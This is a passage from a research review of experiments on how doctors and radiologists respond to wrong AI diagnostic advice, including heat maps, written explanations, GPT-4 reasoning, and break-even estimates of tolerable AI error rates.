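The heat map may not have contained the information radiologists needed to catch the errors. It showed where the suspicious tissue was, with colors from green to red for how suspicious it looked, but the planted errors were in the category the AI assigned. A finding's location is the same whether the AI puts it in category 3 or category 4, and its color is only a vague guide to which is right, so a radiologist could study the map carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

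Taking longer did not reliably help the radiologists avoid the AI's errors. Those who saw a wrong suggestion and still chose the correct category spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds across the whole experiment. But those who followed a suggested category that was too high averaged 113 seconds. They may have been searching for the abnormality that the AI seemed to have found.

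This experiment is not strong evidence that explanations have no effect. If the seven groups across both parts were about equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The 50-point gap between correct and wrong suggestions is also hard to interpret, because the wrong suggestions always came with the same breasts, which may have been harder to rate.

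Nagendran and colleagues measured attention more directly, with eye-tracking glasses. Nineteen intensive care physicians chose doses in a simulation similar to the one Festor and colleagues used, then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation and four explanations on a large screen.

The team counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze settles on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not a significant increase, so physicians do not seem to have turned to the explanations to find out what was wrong. The team attributes the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

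The experiment was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. Based on the published intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 4 fewer fixations to 42 more. The observed rise from 75 to 94 fixations was an increase of 25 percent, not much less than the 37 percent increase for the whole screen. If those two counts are averages for each of the four explanations, the four together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, a larger share than the team's description implies.

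Physicians also blinked 24 times a minute when looking at the AI displays, compared with 12 when looking at the patient, the monitor or the paper chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have read the AI screen less closely.

The physicians may not have needed to read the explanations. The unsafe doses in Festor and colleagues' similar experiment were extreme, and an intensive care physician can reject an absurd dose without knowing how the AI arrived at it. An explanation would matter more when an error looks reasonable, but a physician who sees nothing odd about a recommendation has less reason to read the explanation.

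Physicians' own reports would not have been enough to establish whether they used the explanations. On average, they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how much they had looked at each one.

### Explanations that clinicians misread

Clinicians can also fail to see what is wrong with an explanation. The clearest case is the Michigan trial of biased models, in which some heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs and clinicians still accepted many of the false alarms. The trial did not test whether participants understood the heat maps, so we can only infer from their mistakes that they misunderstood them.

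Researchers have directly tested how well clinicians understand AI output, though not always with wrong advice. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who saw six kinds of AI output. Their understanding varied a lot by kind, and they often overestimated it. In another study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasing amounts of explanation. As the team added the tumor's location and more detail about the AI's confidence, the clinicians found the system harder to understand, and their diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version.

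Such results make it risky to judge explanations by asking clinicians whether they like them, as many studies do. Of the 33 studies in the review that explicitly measured understanding, mostly through ratings, 25 reported a benefit, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. But only 6 of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

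The review also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Adding the map did not improve accuracy significantly. When the map led surgeons to change a decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong. The surgeons had therefore paid attention to the maps, but could not reliably tell when a map was a good reason to change a decision.

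### Good reasons for a wrong answer

The hypothesis depends on wrong answers coming with visibly bad reasons, but an AI can describe an image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it might correctly report a hazy area at the base of the left lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. A physician who checks the description against the X-ray will see that it matches, and may then accept the diagnosis.

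In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 85 doctors and medical students catch AI errors. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays with a diagnosis suggested by a real AI model. The team selected the cases so that 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both. The team told participants that a different AI model had produced the suggestions for each set of 20, although the same model had produced them all.

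Before the experiment, three radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was correct and, separately, how much of the information in each explanation was correct. This gives four combinations:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | Could reveal the error | Could mislead |
| **AI right** | Could cause needless doubt | Could convince |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI if they saw the written explanation than if they saw no explanation.

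Text explanations seem to have made participants more willing to agree with the AI in general. They agreed 67.3 percent of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8 percent with the other displays. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with heat maps. The invented example of an explanation that makes all advice more acceptable involves the same trade-off.

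Participants also liked text best. About 78 percent ranked it first or second of the four displays, and participants thought the model with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text. If a hospital let its doctors choose, they would probably pick text, even though it made them worst at catching errors.

One reason to be cautious about these results is that the team made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after it corrected for their number. Another is that it chose cases partly to spread the explanation scores evenly, so participants may have seen a different mix of helpful and misleading explanations than they would in a hospital. If wrong answers nearly always came with poor explanations, the explanations would help more than they did here. Kayser and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers generally came with less accurate explanations,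 but there were enough exceptions to mislead people.

Still, this is the best evidence that explanations can persuade clinicians to accept errors. It compares each display with no explanation. By a rough count, it includes 500 readings of wrong suggestions per display, more than twice as many as the Johns Hopkins trial. Xu and colleagues' lay participants also did worse when a wrong diagnosis came with written reasons, but their physicians did not clearly do so.

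### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

LLMs can give much longer explanations than the model in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4:

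- a short answer with little or no explanation;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification.

The team kept GPT-4's own mistakes and planted none. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those with the short answer. The paper's abstract concludes that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors". But the radiologists' responses to wrong diagnoses do not support this when compared with the short answer:

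| What GPT-4 provided | Cases GPT-4 got right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 25 to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 63 to 80% |

(The ranges arise because the team reported separate figures for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Radiologists rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave a short answer as when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was not, they followed the diagnosis 94 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81 percent with a short answer. When both were correct, they followed it about 90 percent of the time in either format. The step-by-step reasoning may therefore have made correct diagnoses more persuasive without making wrong ones easier to catch.

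GPT-4 was also right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, which could account for several points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was not significant when they used only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three.

The list of five looks much worse, since radiologists followed its wrong first choice in at least 63 percent of readings. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. Some of these radiologists would probably have given the same wrong diagnosis anyway, as physicians often did in Harada and colleagues' trial of ten-item lists. The radiologists without AI typed their diagnoses for the same 20 patients, so the team could count how often they made the same mistakes as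 GPT-4 on their own.

GPT-4 also misdiagnosed different patients in each of the three formats, because it produced a new answer each time. The wrong diagnoses in the list format may have been more plausible than those in the other two. This makes the comparison between formats much less reliable than if the team had presented the same errors in all three.

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was incorrect than when the explanation was correct, both with the short answer and with the list. This is the opposite of what Kayser and colleagues found and of what the hypothesis predicts. Only five short answers and seven first choices on the lists were wrong, so one or two unusual patients could have produced this pattern.

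### When bad reasons did expose bad answers

Kayser and colleagues' experiment also provides some support for the hypothesis. When right answers came with mostly correct explanations and wrong answers with mostly incorrect ones, participants who saw text and a heat map together were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw text alone. The benefit of the combined display remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

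The heat map may have let participants check the text. For example, a sentence about the base of the left lung is easier to doubt when the map highlights a different area. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful, which would make sense if an incorrect map had alerted them to the error. Their ratings of text did not show this pattern.

Explanations that expose errors can also make clinicians doubt correct answers if the reasons given look wrong. Accuracy with heat maps fell by 4.9 points when the answer and explanation did not match.

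*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that recommends an insulin dose for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that counted most, such as recent blood sugar readings and earlier doses. In three rounds at least a week apart, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

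In ten other trials of the system, the team shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the shuffling. With these explanations, the AI was less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially among the four junior clinicians.

He and colleagues treat this as a warning that poor explanations can mislead, but the clinicians may have noticed the nonsense and reacted sensibly. The team had falsified the explanation but not the recommended dose, so a clinician who doubted the dose because the reasons were absurd would have been doing what the hypothesis predicts. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so it could fall if clinicians prescribed the same dose but felt less sure.

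Under either reading, the clinicians responded to what the explanations contained. In the experiment with non-clinicians that Nagendran and colleagues cite, by contrast, the quality of an explanation made no apparent difference. Eight clinicians and ten cases are too few to conclude much more. To learn whether explanations protect patients from bad doses, the team would have to show clinicians deliberately wrong doses, along with the explanations the AI actually produces for those doses.

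### Arguing against the answer

Most explanations in these experiments supported only the AI's own answer. For example, a box marked the supposed disease, or GPT-4 gave the reasoning that led to its chosen diagnosis. Clinicians who wanted evidence for a different diagnosis had to find it themselves.

The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit used displays designed to make clinicians consider alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases in place of marks on the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. These studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so under the review's rules their risk of bias could be rated no better than moderate.

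When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians in the Johns Hopkins trial gave a wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, even though they saw a comparison image from a past case. Showing past cases is therefore not enough by itself to ensure that physicians catch errors. But the image always showed the disease the AI had diagnosed. If the AI mistook a collapsed lung for pneumonia, the physician saw an example of typical pneumonia and no example of a collapsed lung. Researchers could test whether this matters by planting the same errors for two groups of physicians, showing one group an image of the AI's diagnosis and the other group images of its two most likely diagnoses.

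## Planted errors compared with errors AI makes on its own

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice, but not how often AI is wrong in a hospital or for which patients. A real AI may make fewer mistakes than an experiment plants, and may make them mostly on cases that clinicians also find hard. A few studies have recorded how clinicians handled an AI's own mistakes, and these help show how far the planted-error results apply to practice.

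### Rare errors on hard cases

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's suggested diagnosis and once without, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong on 15 cases, so 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI (2.3 percent) included a wrong suggestion. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

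The paper counts all 93 wrong diagnoses as adopting the AI's error, but the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI in 81 of them and right in only 12. Three of the four tasks had two possible answers each, so when the AI was wrong, any pathologist who was also wrong necessarily gave the same answer.

The published counts give these percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Readings | Without AI | With AI |
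|---|---|---|
| AI right (5,144) | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| AI wrong (120) | 28.3 | 21.7 |

Pathologists did 72 points worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, a larger drop than Gaube and colleagues or Dratsch and colleagues found with the same comparison. They did 7 points worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Most of the 72-point drop did not come from the AI's influence, because pathologists working alone were already 56 points worse on the 15 cases the AI got wrong. Harada and colleagues found the same pattern with diagnosis lists.

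The 7-point drop doesn't show that the pathologists were good at catching errors, because, like Xu and colleagues' physicians, they had little accuracy to lose. They had got 34 diagnoses right alone on these cases and gave up 12 of them (35 percent) after seeing the AI's answer, close to the 39 percent for dermatologists judging moles and melanomas. A few of the 12 may be ordinary inconsistency, since these were hard cases and four weeks had passed. The AI did little harm mainly because it was seldom wrong, and the pathologists had usually got the same cases wrong alone. When it was right, it helped them correct 473 wrong diagnoses.

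The error rate could be higher elsewhere, because the trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied slides to train the model. When the developers tested the model on surgical specimens from two other hospitals, it was clearly worse at distinguishing tumors that began in the lung from tumors that had spread there.

### How harm grows with the size of the error

The largest of these studies, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), covers 140 radiologists and 324 patients' chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes with the predictions of a real AI model. The team measured how far the radiologists' estimates and the AI's predictions were from the average estimate of five chest specialists.

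| Distance of the AI from the specialists | Effect of AI on the radiologists' estimates |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points closer |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points further away |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points further away |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points further away |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points further away |

Each row compares estimates made with and without AI, so the losses don't just reflect the AI failing on harder X-rays. Errors the AI makes on its own also mislead radiologists. If the radiologists' estimates would otherwise have been close to the specialists', a shift of 16.8 points is about a fifth of the way toward the AI's answer.

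The last row includes just 371 estimates, about half of them made without AI. Each patient's X-ray received around 44 readings, so those estimates probably concern only about eight of the AI's predictions. A researcher who plants errors can include as many as the experiment needs.

Some wrong predictions helped the radiologists. When the AI's probability was 20 to 60 points too low, their estimates moved 2 to 3 points closer to the specialists'. They probably tended to overestimate these findings on their own, and the AI's low number brought their estimates down. All of the AI's errors of more than 80 points were overestimates.

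Yu and colleagues warn that their results don't explain why AI helps or hurts, because the AI's accuracy varies with the patient's condition and with what the radiologist would have thought without it. They suggest giving radiologists artificially set predictions in later studies, as planted-error experiments do.

### Fractures the AI missed

A weak AI can also improve average accuracy while making clinicians miss more disease. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists read 336 X-ray images from 48 young people with brittle-bone disease, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The program was not designed for this disease and classified only 74.8 percent of examinations correctly by itself. The radiologists averaged 83.4 percent alone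 and 90.7 percent with it.

In the first round, before the radiologists had seen the AI's output, at least five of the seven disagreed with it on 86 findings, and they were right on 76 of them. This shows that most of the radiologists could judge those 76 findings correctly without the AI, but it does not show that they would overrule the AI after seeing its wrong advice.

Evidence about overruling comes from how the radiologists' answers changed between rounds. The children had 206 fractures, and the AI missed 80 of them. The table gives averages per radiologist, worked out from the published changes:

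| Fractures | Found alone, then given up | Missed alone, then found | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed (80) | 16.3 | 6.7 | −9.6 (−12 points) |
| AI found (126) | 8.7 | 12.6 | +3.9 (+3 points) |

The radiologists became 12 points worse at finding the fractures the AI missed. This omission effect was smaller than the one Taib and colleagues found for cancers without an AI mark. Overall accuracy still rose because false alarms fell from about 59 to 36 per radiologist. Most of the time, when radiologists correctly withdrew a fracture finding, they were agreeing with the AI.

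Since the AI round always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement. The missed fractures may also have been faint ones that radiologists would judge inconsistently from month to month, so the AI may not have caused the whole 12-point loss.

### Second readers who doubted the AI

Clinicians don't always defer to AI advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from a commercial AI for a randomly chosen half of the readings and from another radiologist for the rest. Both kinds of opinion appeared as identical boxes on the image.

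| First reader | Sensitivity, first opinion | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, first opinion | Specificity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

After adjusting for whether the first opinion was right, the team found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. They concluded that second readers were more likely to overturn the AI's mistakes than a colleague's. The table supports this for false alarms, since second readers raised specificity by 8 points when the AI had gone first but did not raise it when a colleague had.

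However, the second readers also rejected 13 correct cancer findings, all from the AI. They seem to have been more skeptical of the AI in general. That helped on healthy breasts, where the AI raised many false alarms, but did harm when the AI had found a cancer. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0), because its first opinions were worse.

The AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognize than a radiologist's. Second readers dismissed 63 percent of the false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those on benign masses. Gaube and colleagues, who labeled the same advice as coming from either an AI or a radiologist, found no significant difference in accuracy.

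Sossavi and colleagues also report that second readers made more corrections when they knew who had read first (19.1 percent, compared with 13.6 percent when they didn't). These percentages match 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, so they appear to cover every reading in each condition, including those where the first reader was human. They are therefore not good evidence that readers were more critical of a first opinion when they knew it came from an AI.

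### Which way the differences push

In the experiments by Gaube, Dratsch, Harada and their colleagues, the advice was wrong in roughly a quarter to a half of the cases. Rates this high exaggerate the average harm across good and bad advice, but they may also make clinicians more suspicious of each error. In the lung trial, a pathologist saw a wrong suggestion about once in 44 cases, and someone who has just seen that many good suggestions is unlikely to be looking for a bad one.

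Planted errors can be more or less plausible than a real AI's mistakes, which could bias the results in either direction. Tschandl and colleagues' random skin diagnoses and Festor and colleagues' extreme doses were probably easier to reject than real mistakes, so those experiments may understate the harm. Gaube and colleagues' errors, which radiologists had checked for plausibility, may have been harder to catch than most real ones.

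Errors that AI makes on its own can also come with a warning that planted errors lack, such as low model confidence. All 15 mistakes in the lung trial were among the 242 cases where the model was least confident, although the pathologists never saw its confidence.

A planted error can lower clinicians' accuracy a lot if it falls on a case they usually get right. A real AI's errors tend to fall on cases that clinicians already get wrong more often, where they have less accuracy to lose. But planted errors may not be spread evenly across easy and hard cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students judged 21 eardrum images with invented AI advice that was wrong on three. They had done worse on those three images even before they saw the advice.

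Physicians probably follow a fictional AI's errors more if they are told that it performs as well as experts or if it starts with a run of correct answers. Sossavi and colleagues' readers, who had studied a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, were more skeptical. But hospitals can also be misled about the quality of a real AI. The fracture program that Pauling and colleagues tested had scored about 90 percent in a published study of adults, and a radiologist who relied on that figure would have greatly overestimated its performance in children with brittle bones.

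These experiments probably overstate how many errors clinicians would accept in practice, because nobody is harmed if a survey participant is careless. But carelessness can't fully explain why participants accept errors, because Yu and colleagues offered radiologists a bonus for effort and inaccurate predictions still misled them. Real stakes could also make some clinicians follow the AI more, if they fear having to justify overruling it in court.

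In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, 231 physicians judged 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung in an online survey. They knew only each patient's age and main symptoms. In a hospital they could have examined the patient, looked at earlier scans or asked a colleague, and any of these might have exposed a mistake. Surveys without these checks probably overstate the harm from erroneous AI advice.

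Using few cases makes the results less reliable but doesn't push them in a particular direction. If two of the wrong suggestions in the eardrum study happened to be unusually convincing, that would be enough to change its result. Studies of real errors have the same problem, since the lung trial's 120 readings cover only 15 cases. Short experiments also can't show whether clinicians learn an AI's weaknesses over months of use.

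Most physicians in the Johns Hopkins trial of explanations were residents, and in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, false alarms misled residents much more than neuroradiologists. Results from junior doctors may therefore overstate the risk among specialists. They could still fairly represent the risk on a night shift where a resident sees the AI's answer first.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that neither years in practice nor a specialty in chest imaging predicted whether AI helped a radiologist. Unaided accuracy didn't predict it either when the team measured accuracy and the AI's effect on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, but only because of chance variation in the measurements. Such variation may also explain why CAD seemed to hinder the best readers in Povyakalo and colleagues'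 analysis.

### Why practice could be worse

Most of these differences suggest that planted-error experiments overstate the harm, but the experiments also leave out much of what makes routine work difficult. The pathologists in the lung trial had no time limit for each case. A tired clinician with interruptions and patients waiting may check the AI's answer less carefully. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied on AI somewhat more with a 10-second countdown. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, which Pauling and colleagues mention as a reason for caution about their own results.

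Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practice. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, an experiment with doctors new to AI will overestimate how well they can catch its errors a few years later.

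The Swedish follow-up of ECG readings provides some direct evidence from routine care. Physicians left 40 percent of the software's errors uncorrected, even though their decisions affected real treatment. Some physicians would have misread the tracing without the software, so the figure isn't a measure of automation bias, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians accept errors only when nothing is at stake.

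### How often an AI can be wrong before it stops helping

The harm from each error has to be weighed against the benefit of good advice. The hospital trial reported by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, allows a rough estimate because it measured both against an unaided baseline. Without explanations, the standard model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If a share *p* of patients gets predictions from the biased model, the average change in accuracy is

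$$(1 - p) \times 2.9 - p \times 11.3$$

This is zero when

$$p = \frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} \approx 0.20$$

The benefit disappears when about 20 percent of the predictions come from the biased model. With heat maps, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, so the threshold rises to 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33 percent.

Neither figure is precise. The break-even share could be from about 5 to 35 percent without heat maps and from about 17 to 48 percent with them, by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. These ranges overlap too much for the trial to establish that heat maps let a hospital tolerate more errors.

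The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Clinicians would trust the AI equally whatever the mix of models. In the trial, half of the AI vignettes used a biased model. If bad predictions were rarer, clinicians might trust them more.
- The biased model would do the same damage to a hospital's patients as it did to the patients in the vignettes.
- Every diagnosis matters equally. If each one lost is twice as harmful as each one gained is helpful, the break-even share without heat maps falls from 20 to about 11 percent.

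The 20 percent is also not an error rate. The standard model made ordinary mistakes too, and its 2.9-point gain already reflects their effect. The biased model was biased on one of the three diagnoses for each patient. If the team scored all three, the benefit would disappear when only about 7 percent of individual predictions were biased.

The same sum for the lung trial gives a very different answer. Pathologists gained 8.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.7 when it was wrong, so the AI could apparently be wrong on 57 percent of cases before it stopped helping. That can't be a safe guide, because an AI that made so many errors would also make them on easy cases, where pathologists have more correct answers to lose. If they gave up 35 percent of their correct answers on cases of average difficulty, they would lose about 29 points, and the break-even rate would fall to about 23 percent.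 (They would probably hold on to easy answers more firmly than that, so the true figure may be higher.)

In Yu and colleagues' study of a real AI, about 18 percent of the radiologists' estimates concerned findings on which the AI was more than 20 points from the specialists. The harm on those findings nearly canceled the benefit on the rest, leaving an average improvement of less than 0.1 points. The similarity between that 18 percent and the other study's break-even point of 20 percent is a coincidence, since the two studies define a bad prediction differently. The AI did improve the radiologists' sensitivity, so the result also depends on the measure.

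Some AI systems perform much better than break-even in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with the same specificity. They also did not appear to miss more cancers with AI, since cancer developed between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

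Both systems made mistakes on their own, and these totals include any harm those mistakes caused. But the totals don't show what doctors did when the AI was wrong.
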